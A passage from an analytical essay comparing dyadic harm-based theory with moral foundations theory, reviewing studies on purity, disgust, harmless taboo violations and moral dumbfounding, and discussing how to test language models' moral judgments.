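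This is good evidence against a simple form of the harm account, though a dyadic theorist has several replies. Participants had time to reflect on their harm ratings, and some may have used "gross" to mean morally repulsive. Eating a pet is also far stranger than pricking a finger, and strangeness alone can affect judgments. Dungan and colleagues suggest that purity norms evolved to protect people from disease, which is a kind of harm. But a norm can exist because it prevents harm even if people don't think of harm when they apply it, and dyadic theory is about what people perceive.

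Dungan and colleagues also cite earlier experiments on intention, which dyadic theory treats as part of harm. People distinguished less between accidental and deliberate acts when the acts were impure than when they were harmful. They tended to attribute eating human flesh to a person's character even when a gunman had forced the person to do it.

### What questionnaires can separate

The broadest evidence for the weak claim comes from the MFQ-2. Atari and colleagues tested 116 statements in five countries and kept 50 for their main study of 3,902 people in 19 nations. They then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that the same people tend to endorse together. The final 36 statements fell into the six groups they had predicted. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (Doğruyol and colleagues, 2019) used a shorter questionnaire in 30 societies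 and supported the original five foundations, although individual items worked differently in Western and other cultures. However, Atari and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 countries in which that shorter questionnaire did not allow meaningful comparisons.

Purity is the weakest of the six groups. A statement's loading is close to 1 if it belongs strongly to a group and close to 0 if it doesn't. The statement that chastity is an important virtue had a loading of 0.84 on purity, admiration for people who remain virgins until marriage had 0.79, and unease about an acquaintance's harmless sexual fetish had 0.48. The other three statements, about foul language, natural medicines and treating the body as a temple, all had loadings below 0.30, and the one about the temple fit authority better. The purity scale therefore most clearly measures an attitude to sex.

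Purity was also the only foundation to fail the researchers' test of whether averages can be compared between nations. Average purity scores ranged from 2.5 in Ireland to 4.2 in Egypt, but part of this gap may come from differences in how people interpret the questions. In a separate, mostly American sample, purity correlated at 0.72 with religiosity and only 0.40 with sensitivity to disgust. Authority correlated almost as well with disgust (0.31), which gives little support to the strong claim that disgust has a special connection to purity.

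The MFQ-2 has no questions about how harmful an act seems, so a woman who values chastity because she thinks casual sex ruins lives could give the same answers as one who values it for its own sake. The six groups show that people can value care and purity to different degrees, but they don't show that purity influences people's judgments independently of perceived harm.

### Shared and distinct activity in the brain

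Brain imaging is another way to look for separate mechanisms. Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, recorded the brain activity of 64 people as they judged short scenarios. Compared with breaches of convention, moral violations of all kinds activated regions that people use to think about what others believe and intend. This fits dyadic theory, in which moral judgment depends on perceiving minds.

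A machine-learning algorithm could also reliably tell from a person's brain activity which foundation the scenario involved, according to UC Santa Barbara, where Hopp did the research as a doctoral student. Hopp attributes this to distinct activity for each foundation.

However, scenarios about different foundations also tend to differ in subject. A story about a corpse might bring to mind different images from a story about a flag, whether or not the reader condemns either. An algorithm could use those differences to tell the foundations apart without detecting separate ways of judging. The same objection applies to a classifier that identifies foundations from a language model's activations.

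### The case against purity

Dyadic theorists also argue that the concept of purity is too muddled to correspond to any mechanism. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2022) reviewed psychology articles from 1990 to 2019, found 158 that defined moral purity, and sorted the definitions into about nine meanings.

| What purity means | Share of papers | Example of a measure |
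|---|---|---|
| Not provoking disgust | 87% | Whether someone did something disgusting |
| Avoiding disease | 82% | A person eats rotten meat |
| Chastity and sexual taboos | 78% | A teenager has a sexual encounter with a neighbor of 67 |
| The natural order | 55% | Whether someone did something unnatural |
| Respect for God | 51% | People should follow religious beliefs |
| Spiritual integrity | 50% | Signing away one's soul |
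| Self-control | 25% | Whether someone could control his or her desires |
| Being moral in general | 23% | People should be moral individuals |
| Clean thoughts | 15% | Someone meditates to keep impure thoughts away |

The average definition combined between three and four of these meanings, and 116 papers defined purity one way and measured it another. About 76% of the definitions contrasted purity with harm. Gray and colleagues conclude that the common feature of these acts is the absence of obvious harm to another person. They compare purity to the category of animals that are not cats, which is so varied that nobody could draw a typical member.

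The 76% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 16% of the definitions explicitly said that purity violations need not involve harm. The other 60% only listed purity as something different from harm, as almost any list of separate foundations would. Gray and colleagues coded the definitions themselves and openly favor dyadic theory, though they published all 158 definitions so that others could check the coding.

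Dyadic theorists also cite experiments in which ordinary Americans compared the scenarios that psychologists use. Participants found loyalty violations the most similar to one another, followed by harm and then purity. They also thought purity violations fit the definition of purity less well than harm and loyalty violations fit theirs. This is better evidence that the concept of purity is muddled, but it concerns only purity. Dyadic theorists can't argue that the concept of loyalty is incoherent, so they need evidence about perceived harm to show that loyalty has no independent effect.

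Even for purity, incoherence doesn't imply that harm explains everything, because purity could break up into the separate concerns of avoiding disease, obeying God and controlling oneself. The argument for a single concern rests on another finding that Gray and colleagues cite. When people rated standard scenarios for both harm and impurity, the two ratings correlated at 0.89. People also rated the harmful acts as more impure than the acts that psychologists had chosen as examples of impurity.

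Gray and colleagues suggest that people sometimes use "impure" to mean just "immoral". If so, the 0.89 figure may reflect how people use that word more than how they think about purity as a concern. Dungan and colleagues asked about grossness instead, and found that people clearly distinguished it from harm.

The evidence on disgust is more damaging to the strong claim. Researchers have exposed people to bad smells, dirty desks or revolting films to see whether disgust makes them condemn acts more severely. A meta-analysis pooling many such experiments put the effect at only 0.11 standard deviations, and at about zero after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. Disgust also seemed to increase condemnation of other violations more than of purity violations, the reverse of what a dedicated purity mechanism should produce.

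### The reply, and what each side concedes

Defenders of moral foundations theory have answered some of these criticisms by changing their measures. Atari and colleagues dropped a question about whether God would approve, because it made purity partly a measure of religious belief. They wrote new statements on several aspects of purity and say that it "remained a unified construct", but this is hard to accept because half the statements loaded weakly. Dividing fairness into equality and proportionality was perhaps a better answer. People's scores on the two correlated at only 0.21 on average across the 19 nations, and the division did not undermine the theory. Its supporters could divide purity in the same way if the evidence required it.

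Moral pluralists also question why morality should have only one basis. Atari and colleagues point out that Western researchers developed the main single-source theories by studying mostly Western populations. In their own data, endorsement of purity rose more with a nation's cultural distance from the United States than endorsement of any other foundation. This is a reasonable warning against generalizing from American students, although the same data failed the test of whether purity scores can be compared between nations. Dyadic theorists can also give their usual reply that people in culturally distant societies see more victims.

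Each side has conceded some points. Atari and colleagues accept that the original questionnaire neglected equality and worked poorly in many countries, and that the division into individualizing and binding foundations may depend on culture. Gray and colleagues accept that impure acts are less obviously harmful than assault or theft, and that some people treat them as true moral wrongs. Shweder's Brahmin interviewees, for example, thought it universally wrong for a widow to eat fish, even in private. Gray and colleagues also concede that calling every wrong a harm is like calling every creature in a zoo an animal. It is accurate, but it hides much of the variety.

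Members of the brain-imaging team interpret their results differently. Hopp told UC Santa Barbara that single-source and pluralist theories "are not necessarily mutually exclusive approaches", since different moral judgments use shared brain regions. But in PsyPost's *New neuroscience research provides fascinating insights into the mystery of moral cognition* (2023), his co-author René Weber said that morality does not arise from a single concern such as harm. He thinks moral judgments are diverse because people face many different problems of cooperation.

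## What would show that judgments reduce to harm

The claim that morality comes down to harm could mean any of five things, so the two camps have sometimes argued about different claims. In their reply published by SPSP, Haidt, Graham and Peter Ditto quote a 2012 statement by dyadic theorists that "all morality is understood through the lens of harm". They point out that Schein and Gray, in a 2015 paper, tested only whether harm is "central" for liberals and conservatives alike. A concern can be central, meaning the most common or the quickest to come to mind, while other concerns also count. Haidt and his co-authors accept that harm is the most common concern, at least in Western cultures.

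The table lists the five claims and what each theory predicts about them.

| Claim about a person or model | Dyadic theory | Moral foundations theory |
|---|---|---|
| It rates harmful acts as the worst | True | Usually true, since most people care a great deal about suffering |
| Its harm ratings predict its wrongness ratings | True, and strongly | True, because care is a foundation and many disloyal or impure acts also hurt someone |
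| At equal harm, the type of act adds nothing | True, apart from the effects of broken norms and negative feelings | False for at least some types |
| Changing the harm changes the verdict | True for every type of act | True for care, but weaker or absent for purity |
| It has a single internal scale | Probably true | False on the strong version, open on the weak one |

Judgments reduce to harm only if equally harmful acts get the same verdict regardless of their type, and changing the harm changes the verdict. Either condition can hold without the other.

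A ranking of acts by wrongness is weak evidence about whether judgments reduce to harm. A person can rate murder as the worst of all acts and still condemn incest for reasons unrelated to harm. The ranking also depends on which acts researchers choose. People rated the purity violations in the Moral Foundations Vignettes as the most wrong on average, but the care violations in that set include fairly mild acts, such as chuckling at an amputee.

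Finding a single internal scale for wrongness wouldn't show that a model judges by harm alone either, because the model could combine harm and impurity into one score. A model that does judge by harm alone could also represent physical and emotional harm separately. So the number of directions that researchers find in a model's activations doesn't determine whether its judgments reduce to harm.

Dyadic theory also gives some weight to broken norms and negative feelings. If people condemn an impure act more than an equally harmful injury, the theory's defenders can therefore attribute the difference to the impure act being stranger or more disgusting. Researchers can test the first explanation by controlling for strangeness. Controlling for disgust is harder to justify. On the strong version of moral foundations theory, the purity mechanism works through disgust, so removing the effect of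 disgust would also remove the effect of purity.

### Two judges who see the same harm

A made-up example shows why a high correlation is not enough. Two judges rate the same eight acts and agree on how harmful each one is. The four care violations have harm ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the four purity violations have ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Judge A uses one formula for all eight acts:

wrongness = 0.5 + 0.8 × harm

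Judge B uses the same formula but adds 1 point for every purity violation.

| Harm rating | Care violation, either judge | Purity violation, judge A | Purity violation, judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 3.7 | – | – |

Only judge A's verdicts reduce to harm, but harm and wrongness still correlate at about 0.86 for judge B, so harm accounts for 74% of the variation in B's verdicts. A researcher who looked only at the correlation would probably conclude that little besides harm affects B's verdicts. Changing the harm wouldn't distinguish the two judges either, because one more point of harm raises both judges' verdicts by 0.8.

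To tell them apart, a researcher has to compare acts of different types at the same level of harm. The usual method is a regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes when the others stay the same:

W = a + bH + cT + d(H × T)

W is wrongness, H is harm, and T is 1 for a purity violation and 0 for a care violation. The number c is how much impurity adds to wrongness when there is no harm, and d is how much more or less harm matters when the act is impure. Judgments reduce to harm only if c and d are both zero. Judge B's judgments don't, because its c is 1, although its d is 0.

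Random error in the harm ratings can distort this comparison. Suppose a quarter of the variation in harm ratings within each type of act is noise. The regression would then tend to estimate the weight of harm as 0.6 instead of 0.8, so it would correct too little for care violations being more harmful on average. Judge A would seem to condemn care violations 0.2 points more than equally harmful purity violations, and judge B's extra point for purity would shrink to 0.8. In a set of acts like this one, noisy ratings make a judge look closer to the harm account than it is, unless it already fits that account perfectly.

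Comparisons between predictors, such as harm's thirty-to-one advantage over disgust in attitudes to genetically modified food, have a similar weakness. *No absolutism here* (2016) reports that harm was the best predictor even among "absolutists", who say they would oppose such food whatever the consequences. The researchers who had collected the data disputed the analysis, and put the ratio at only 5.4 in a model that also included anger. But even a ratio of thirty would show only that harm was the stronger predictor, which is also true for judge B.

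### When the verdict comes first

Comparing acts at equal harm can also mislead, if the harm ratings come from the verdicts. Imagine a judge C who condemns the eight acts exactly as judge B does but has no separate sense of how harmful they are. When someone asks about harm, C works backwards from the verdict, using judge A's formula in reverse:

harm = (wrongness − 0.5) / 0.8

The first purity violation, which B considered harmless, has a wrongness of 1.5, so C reports a harm of 1.25. C's answers for all eight acts fall exactly on judge A's line, so harm and wrongness correlate perfectly. The type of act doesn't seem to help predict wrongness any further, although C reached every verdict without using harm.

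In reverse inference, people first judge an act wrong and then infer that it is harmful. Dyadic completion predicts that people will do this to some extent, and Haidt, Graham and Ditto accept that completion happens. *Representations of moral violations* draws a related distinction between the acts that people class as moral violations and the features they ascribe to anything in that class. If harmfulness is one of those features, people will call an act harmful because they have classed it as immoral.

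The problem affects some of the main evidence for the harm account. *Harm mediates the disgust immorality link* reports three studies of disgusting acts, including sex acts and religious blasphemy. People who felt more disgust condemned the acts more, but in many cases this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for perceived harm. Disgusting acts may seem wrong only because they seem harmful, but judge C would produce the same result. C's harm ratings are a copy of its verdicts, so controlling for them would remove the effect of disgust, or of anything else that shaped the verdicts.

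Asking the two questions separately removes part of the problem. Someone who has just called an act extremely wrong may feel awkward about calling it harmless. A language model computes its second answer from text that includes its first, so a researcher should ask about harm in one conversation and wrongness in another. But this wouldn't identify judge C, who would infer harm from wrongness even if nobody had asked about wrongness.

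Rewriting the scenario to change the harm is a better test. Suppose a morgue attendant dresses up a corpse and poses for photographs with it. In one version, the dead man has no living relatives and nobody ever finds out. In the other, his daughter walks in and is distraught. If only harm matters, the second version should seem much worse. Judges A and B would both judge it more harshly. Judge C, who looks only at what the attendant does to the corpse, would judge both versions the same.

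C would also report the same amount of harm in both versions, so a researcher who used that rating to check the rewriting might mistakenly conclude that it had failed to change the perceived harm. A plainer question, such as whether the daughter suffered, would avoid this mistake. Another useful test is to make the opposite change, adding only that the man's religion strictly forbids anyone to photograph the dead. If the harm ratings rise, the judge may be inferring harm from wrongness, or may believe that breaking the rule hurts the dead man's soul. Asking who is worse off can help separate these two explanations.

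Experiments that change the harm are therefore better evidence than correlations. *The Moral Domain* (2025), a handbook chapter, restates the harm account in causal terms, arguing that intuitive and culturally flexible perceptions of harm drive people's sense of right and wrong. Womick and colleagues' experiments on assumptions about vulnerability do change the harm, but judge B's verdicts would have changed in them too.

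### Strange acts and mild acts

If a researcher finds that people condemn purity violations more than equally harmful injuries, the difference might still come from some feature of the scenarios other than impurity. Gray and Keeney argued in 2015 that psychologists' purity scenarios were both weirder and less severe than their harm scenarios. The purity examples that Gray and colleagues later collected include having an untidy living space and deliberately wearing clothes that don't match. People may respond differently to a murder and an untidy room because murder is much more serious. And if every purity violation in a study is bizarre, judge B's extra point could be a penalty for strangeness. Dyadic theorists compare basing a theory of morality on such cases to basing a theory of mammals on the platypus.

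In a reply published by SPSP the same year, Graham, Haidt and Ditto object that Gray's group, including Keeney, had tested a caricature of their theory. The caricature treats each foundation as a mechanism sealed off from the others, so any harm that people see in an impure act counts against the theory. The three say they claim only an inborn readiness to moralize several concerns. That is a reasonable answer to the finding that people see harm in impure acts, but it doesn't show whether strangeness explains the differences between purity and harm, which requires an experiment.

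Rottman and Young (2019) found that people's judgments of harmful acts depended heavily on how often or on how large a scale someone committed them. Judgments of purity violations depended on this much less. For example, it made relatively little difference whether someone ate a small or a large amount of a dead person's flesh. Rottman and Young proposed that when people judge purity, they respond to whether there is any trace of impurity at all. A dyadic theorist could answer that eating any human flesh is so bizarre that people hardly notice the quantity.

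In a master's project at the University of Minnesota Duluth, *Disentangling Weirdness from Moral Purity*, Boots (2025) tested that answer by inventing acts that were both harmful and weird. In one, a man throws a microwave at a cow, and in another, someone releases a hungry circus bear inside an elementary school. In a pilot study, people rated these acts about as weird as the purity violations but more harmful and less impure. Then 314 Americans rated the wrongness of 30 acts, ten of each kind, from 1 to 100. For each act, they saw either a small version, such as touching one corpse inappropriately, or a large one, such as touching 20.

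| Average wrongness (1 to 100) | Small version | Large version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful acts | 68.5 | 80.2 |
| Weird harmful acts | 72.7 | 81.9 |
| Purity violations | 73.4 | 75.3 |

The size of the act mattered for both kinds of harmful act, but the small difference for purity violations could easily have been due to chance. Weirdness reduced the effect of size by only about 3 points according to Boots's statistical model, while impurity reduced it by about 10. A general tendency to give extreme ratings doesn't explain the result either, because the weird harmful acts started from almost the same average rating as the purity violations and still rose by 9 points.

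This is good evidence that strangeness alone doesn't explain why size matters less for purity. It is less conclusive about harm, because participants in the main study rated only wrongness. Twenty corpses can't suffer any more than one can, so the larger versions may not have seemed more harmful. A dyadic theorist could say that the verdicts stayed the same because the perceived harm did. But that wouldn't easily explain why the small purity violations, which belong to a group that people in the pilot rated less harmful, seemed at least as wrong as the small harmful acts. Disgust could explain it, which again raises the question of whether disgust belongs to purity.

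The number of scenarios also matters. Theriault and Young (2018) point out that if researchers average over a few scenarios and test only for differences between people, their conclusions apply only to those scenarios. To draw conclusions about purity in general, researchers have to treat the scenarios as a sample from a larger population, as they do the participants. With only two purity scenarios, an unusual feature of one of them can look like a fact about purity. Boots's analysis allowed for differences between scenarios, but ten of each kind is still a small sample.

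### What the word "harm" includes

The wording of the question can also decide the result. People often call acts "harmful" or "cruel" because they already consider them unjustified. Piazza, Sousa and colleagues (2019), in *Which appraisals are foundational to moral judgment?*, argue that questions using such words already favor the harm account. They point out that people accept a great deal of suffering, such as that caused by boxing matches and prison sentences. If people rate a boxer's punch as less "harmful" than the same punch in a bar, their ratings reflect more than the pain it causes.

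Piazza and colleagues therefore asked whether an act "caused someone pain" or reduced someone's well-being, and separately whether it was unjust, unfair, selfish or dishonest, and whether it was impure or made the participant feel sick. In their first study, 155 Americans described a real wrong they had recently witnessed or heard about. Injustice predicted how wrong they thought it was (standardized weight 0.48) better than harm did (0.29), and none of the other concerns made a reliable difference. This gave little support to moral foundations theory, but the sample probably included few wrongs such as incest or treason, which people rarely witness.

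The other studies used ten scenarios, two for each of the five original foundations. The scenarios included the dog meal and a woman who burns her country's flag in private. The table shows in how many scenarios each concern reliably predicted judgments of wrongness, after controlling for the other concerns.

| Participants and question | Injustice | Harm | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 206 Americans, "wrong" | 9 | 3 | 7 |
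| 251 Americans, "morally wrong" | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| 414 Greek students, "wrong" | 10 | 5 | 7 |

Adding "morally" seems to have helped the harm account. Dyadic theorists might expect this, since they have long complained that "wrong" is vague and covers even misspelling a word. But the second American study was also larger and dropped a preliminary yes-or-no question. In one of its seven scenarios, the flag burning, more perceived harm went with less condemnation. When the researchers analyzed all ten scenarios together, harm had a slightly lower weight with "morally wrong" (0.13) than with "wrong" (0.16). Impurity had weights of 0.32 and 0.39, and injustice had the largest weight in both studies.

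These results count against the idea that pain and lost well-being explain all condemnation. They are weaker evidence for what should replace it, because "unjust" and "unfair" are even closer in meaning to "wrong" than "harmful" is. Perceived injustice strongly predicted condemnation of the private flag burning, though it isn't obvious to whom that act would be unjust. Perhaps participants used "unjust" to mean "wrong". "Impure" has the same problem. Piazza and colleagues also ran their analyses without "unjust", but the remaining questions still asked about unfairness and selfishness. The researchers also measured these perceptions without changing them, so reverse inference could affect every column of the table.

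A dyadic theorist could add that asking whether an act "caused someone pain" is too narrow, because it leaves out damage to a soul or a community. That question does miss some of the harm people perceive, but a broader one would partly measure condemnation. Researchers should ask both and report whether the conclusion changes. Piazza and Sousa note that people can see one act as harmful, unjust and disrespectful at the same time, and that each perception can add to the verdict. Researchers therefore shouldn't make a person or a model pick just one.

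### What is easier and harder with language models

Several of these problems are easier to solve with a language model. A person who has rated the morgue story remembers it, and may guess the study's purpose when they see a second version. A researcher can avoid this by starting a new conversation with the model for each version, and can repeat the question hundreds of times. Repeating it makes the estimate for that model more precise, but isn't the same as surveying hundreds of different judges.

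A researcher can also change a single sentence and know that everything else in the input stayed the same. This makes it practical to write many scenarios of each type, vary the harm in all of them, and treat them as a sample, as Theriault and Young recommend. But changing one sentence can change more than the harm. When the daughter walks into the morgue, the attendant also seems more careless. Strangeness may be easier to account for than it is with people, because researchers could use token probabilities, for models that give access to them, to measure how unlikely each scenario's text is, as a rough check on how unusual the act is.

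Other problems are harder with models than with people. Dyadic theorists prefer quick, intuitive ratings of harm. A researcher can stop a model from writing out its reasoning before it answers, but nobody knows whether the resulting answers correspond to human intuition. The word "harmful" may also cause more trouble with models. Developers train chatbots to refuse "harmful" requests, which can include requests for offensive or sexual material. A post-trained model might therefore call an act harmful because it resembles the content its developer restricts, even if the model would not name a victim.

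The most serious difficulty is that the well-known scenarios may be in a model's training text. The story of the family who eat their dog, for example, may appear there alongside articles by psychologists who call it a harmless violation of purity and by dyadic theorists who deny that it is harmless. If a model rates the meal low in harm and high in wrongness, it may be repeating the psychologists who call it harmless. Changing the dog to a cat might not prevent this. Researchers need new scenarios, and they need to check that people see about as much harm, impurity and strangeness in them as in the old ones.

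## Harmless wrongs and invented victims

Dyadic theory and moral foundations theory make similar predictions about assault or treason, which hurt people and often break other rules too. They make opposite predictions about an act that the person judging it believes hurt nobody, so psychologists have written stories with no obvious victim. In these stories, the act is private, everyone involved consents or is already dead, and nobody else finds out.

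Most answers to such a story fit both theories. Only condemnation from someone who sincerely sees no victim counts against dyadic theory. Psychologists have argued since the 1990s about whether people really respond that way.

### Bothered without a victim

The adults in the 1993 interviews heard five such stories: the dog meal, the broken promise, the man who has sex with a chicken, a woman who cuts up her old national flag to clean her bathroom, and a brother and sister who kiss passionately in a secret hiding place. After each one, Haidt and colleagues asked the adults whether anyone was hurt and whether seeing it happen would bother them. The disgusting stories bothered most adults (79% for the chicken, 72% for the dog and 68% for the kiss), while the flag and the promise bothered fewer than half.

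The researchers then checked how often each answer matched the person's moral judgment, meaning whether the person thought the act was wrong even in a country where it was the custom. An answer matched if the person saw a victim and condemned the act, or saw no victim and did not condemn it. The researchers compared seven "moralizing" groups with four "permissive" ones. The moralizing groups, which were all the poorer participants and the better-off children in Recife, mostly condemned the acts and wanted someone to intervene. The permissive groups, which were the three sets of university students and the better-off children in Philadelphia, mostly did neither.

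| | Answer about harm matched the judgment | Answer about being bothered matched the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive groups | 66% (about 58% by chance) | 55% (about 46% by chance) |
| Moralizing groups | 56% (about 45% by chance) | 70% (about 59% by chance) |

Haidt and colleagues concluded that in the moralizing groups, feeling bothered predicted moral judgment better than seeing harm did. They didn't report how often the answers would match by chance, but their published averages allow a rough estimate. The moralizing groups condemned about three quarters of the stories, were bothered by about two thirds and saw a victim in about 40%. When people answer "yes" to most questions about wrongness, those answers will match more often with answers to another question that also gets mostly "yes", even if the two are unrelated. That alone would put the bother question about 14 points ahead,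 which is the lead the researchers found. In both kinds of group, answers to each question matched judgments of wrongness roughly ten points more often than chance would predict. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that either one was more closely tied to people's judgments.

Another analysis in the same paper is better evidence against the harm account. The researchers kept only the cases in which an adult was bothered by an act but said it hurt nobody. In those cases, an average of 51% still wanted someone to stop or punish the person in the story. The figure was 78% among the poorer adults in Philadelphia and 16% among the students at the University of Pennsylvania. Dyadic theory can explain this only if many of these adults perceived a harm they didn't report.

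### Condemnation without a reason

The best-known harmless story concerns Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once while traveling in France. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) had an interviewer argue with students who objected. If a student mentioned the dangers of inbreeding, for example, the interviewer could point to the contraception. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that of the 31 participants, all students at the University of Virginia, 20% called the sex OK at first and 32% did by the end. The rest still objected. According to Haidt, many people end up saying they can't explain it but just know it's wrong.

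In Haidt's explanation, people feel a flash of revulsion, know at once that the act is wrong, and look for reasons only when asked. Western participants then tend to talk about harm, because people in their culture usually justify condemnation that way. In the 1993 interviews, a child who disapproved of the woman with the flag suggested hesitantly that the flag might clog the drain. Haidt and colleagues also cite experiments by Paul Rozin in which people refused to drink juice with a cockroach in it, and still refused after he told them the cockroach was sterile.

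The implied dumbfounding rate of 68% is too high, because it includes everyone who still objected, even those who had a reason. To measure dumbfounding more carefully, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, recorded whether people admitted having no reason and whether they offered only an unsupported declaration such as "it's just wrong". The rate depended on the measure and on whether people spoke to an interviewer or used a computer. In two of their studies, the rate was 20% and 16%, or 32% and 24% when they also counted unsupported declarations in written answers.

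Even these lower rates would be a problem for dyadic theory if dumbfounded people had really stopped believing in the harm. But people can lose an argument about whether an act is harmful and still believe that it is.

### Inventing a victim, or doubting the story

Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward gave a different account of such stories in 2014. They ran five studies using acts such as watching animals have sex to become aroused, or sexually defiling a corpse. People perceived victims in these supposedly harmless wrongs, and reading about them brought harm to mind and made people perceive more suffering. Gray, Schein and Ward concluded that people complete the template automatically, which would mean that the victims they mention are not just excuses made up for an interviewer.

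This is a good reply to the charge that talk of harm is mere rationalization, but it doesn't rule out reverse inference. Haidt and colleagues had proposed in 1993 that harm and judgment influence each other, and that feelings are a further source of condemnation. Automatic completion fits their model as well as it fits Gray's, because an inference can be quick and effortless even when it follows the judgment.

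Royzman and colleagues asked whether people believe the story about Julie and Mark, which was written to involve no harm. They had 24 students rate parts of it from 0 ("not believable at all") to 100. The students found it believable that the siblings would keep their secret (83), but not that the sex would leave the relationship unharmed (25) or have no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20).

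The next study repeated the dumbfounding interview with 28 students, 21 of whom objected to the sex. The interviewer gave them a list of possible reasons, most of them about harm, and later told them it was "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". None of the 19 who heard this changed their verdict, but the average number of listed reasons they gave fell from about two to 0.3. At some point, 15 of the 21 chose an option stating that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, so they appeared dumbfounded. When the interviewer asked what they believed, though, all 21 said they couldn't accept that there would be no bad consequences. Most of those confronted with the contradiction said they had felt pressured or thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm had occurred.

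This result weakens the dumbfounding interview as a test of the harm account. Participants may give up a reason out of politeness, and an interviewer can't distinguish this from a change of belief. The same worry applies when a researcher tells a language model that an act harms nobody and then asks for a second verdict. The model may drop harm from its explanation because the prompt has ruled it out, regardless of what determined its first rating.

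In their last study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students three times over a semester, so that answers about harm were less likely to be excuses for a recent verdict. 68% said it was not OK for the siblings to have sex. Only 14 students both accepted that the sex did no harm and held that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if someone gets hurt. Four of the 14 had still condemned the siblings. When interviewed, one of the four said he had only meant to describe the prevailing norm, and two revised their answers to make them consistent. That left one dumbfounded student out of 53, or about 2%.

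In this study, perceived harm predicted condemnation better than disgust did. Disbelief that the relationship would survive unharmed correlated with condemnation at 0.60, compared with 0.30 for disgust, and disgust no longer reliably predicted condemnation once the researchers included both. But Royzman and colleagues accept that some students may have inferred the harm from their belief that the act was wrong. A delay of several weeks doesn't prevent that, because a student who still thinks incest is wrong can make the same inference again.

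Their near-zero figure for dumbfounding doesn't settle the question dyadic theory raises, because people can condemn harmless acts without being dumbfounded. Students counted as dumbfounded only if they had no acceptable reason for condemning the siblings. The 42% who thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody is harmed had a reason, so they didn't qualify. But moral foundations theory predicts that such people exist, and their stated principle contradicts the harm account.

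Dyadic theorists can fairly reply that many of those students may base the rule on harm even if they see none in the case at hand. When Royzman and colleagues asked the students why such acts are inherently wrong, about 71% appealed to bad consequences on a larger scale. The researchers' small test of the flag story is harder to explain this way. Seven of 26 students called the woman's behavior morally wrong, and they talked about respect for their country and its history, not about anyone who would suffer.

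### The dead-dog study of three models

The 2025 preprint *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* applied this approach to three OpenAI models: GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5. The models judged harmless taboo acts that people strongly condemn. Their judgments resembled people's, but they condemned the acts slightly less than people typically do and were slightly less inclined to prevent them. The models' ratings of how bothersome an act was predicted their ratings of how wrong it was, but their ratings of how harmful it was did not. The preprint concludes that the structure of human moral intuition can emerge from language alone.

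This result appears to be evidence that these three models don't judge right and wrong by perceived harm alone. It is less clear that they judge as people do. The result resembles the 1993 finding about moralizing groups, but base rates could explain that finding, and Royzman's students showed nearly the opposite pattern. It is also odd that the models are lenient yet rely on bother, since the most lenient groups in 1993 were the ones whose judgments matched their answers about harm more often.

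The number of stories also matters. In the 1993 interviews, for example, the share of adults who wanted someone to intervene correlated across the five stories at about 0.88 with the share who were bothered and about 0.74 with the share who saw a victim. Five stories are far too few to show which relationship is stronger, and dropping one could change which correlation is higher. Asking a model about the same five stories a thousand times wouldn't solve this.

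Harm may also have failed to predict wrongness because the acts were supposed to be harmless. If a model gives every act the lowest possible harm rating, the ratings can't predict anything because they never vary, even if the same model's verdicts on assault and theft follow harm closely. The correlation would then be uninformative, but the ratings would still show that the model calls acts seriously wrong while rating them harmless. For harmless wrongs, the average harm rating of the condemned acts is therefore better evidence than the strength of the correlation.

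Finally, perceived harm could make an act seem wrong by making it bother people. Seeing someone get hurt bothers most people, and a person who expects Julie and Mark to regret their night together may be bothered for that reason. If harm works this way, a regression that includes both harm and bother will attribute most of the effect to bother. Disgust is a narrower feeling than bother, which may be partly why it was a weaker predictor than harm among Royzman's students.

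Dyadic theory counts negative feeling as an ingredient of moral judgment, so it is consistent with more bothersome acts being judged more wrong when all the acts seem somewhat harmful. Acts that a judge finds very wrong but not at all harmful are hard to reconcile with the theory.

### What "bothersome" can mean for a model

In the interviews, people had to imagine seeing the act, and they could answer by noticing how it felt. A language model has no experience of such scenes to draw on, so its rating of how bothersome an act is must come from somewhere else. It may reflect how people in its training text react to such acts, or how its developer trained it to describe its own reactions. It may also be little more than a second rating of wrongness. "Bothersome" is arguably closer in meaning to "wrong" than "harmful" is, and if a model treats "bothersome" and "wrong" as near-synonyms, one rating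 will predict the other without showing what either is based on.

People can be bothered by an act without judging it wrong. Adults in Philadelphia were the most likely to be bothered by the 1993 stories, but the students among them were the most reluctant to condemn the acts described. A researcher could check whether a model makes the same distinction by asking it to rate things that are unpleasant to watch but plainly innocent, such as surgery or a child being sick on a bus. If the model rates these as bothersome but not wrong, its bother ratings measure something other than wrongness.

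There is some evidence that emotion can influence models' verdicts. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) induced emotions in seven models and then had them judge how acceptable various acts were. Positive emotions made the acts seem more acceptable and negative ones less so, and the effect reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no judgments. Because the researchers changed the emotion, this is better evidence about causes than a correlation between two ratings. But an induced emotion is different from a reaction to the act. The more capable models were also less susceptible, so the finding may apply only weakly to a model such as GPT-5.

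The models' likely familiarity with the stories is a particular problem here because the abstract of the 1993 paper states that affective reactions predicted many people's judgments better than harmfulness did. A model that had learned from discussions of the paper could reproduce both the verdicts and the relation between them. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, caution more generally against using models in place of human participants. If bother still predicted wrongness and harm still didn't for newly invented taboo acts, it would be much less likely that the models were repeating Haidt's conclusion.

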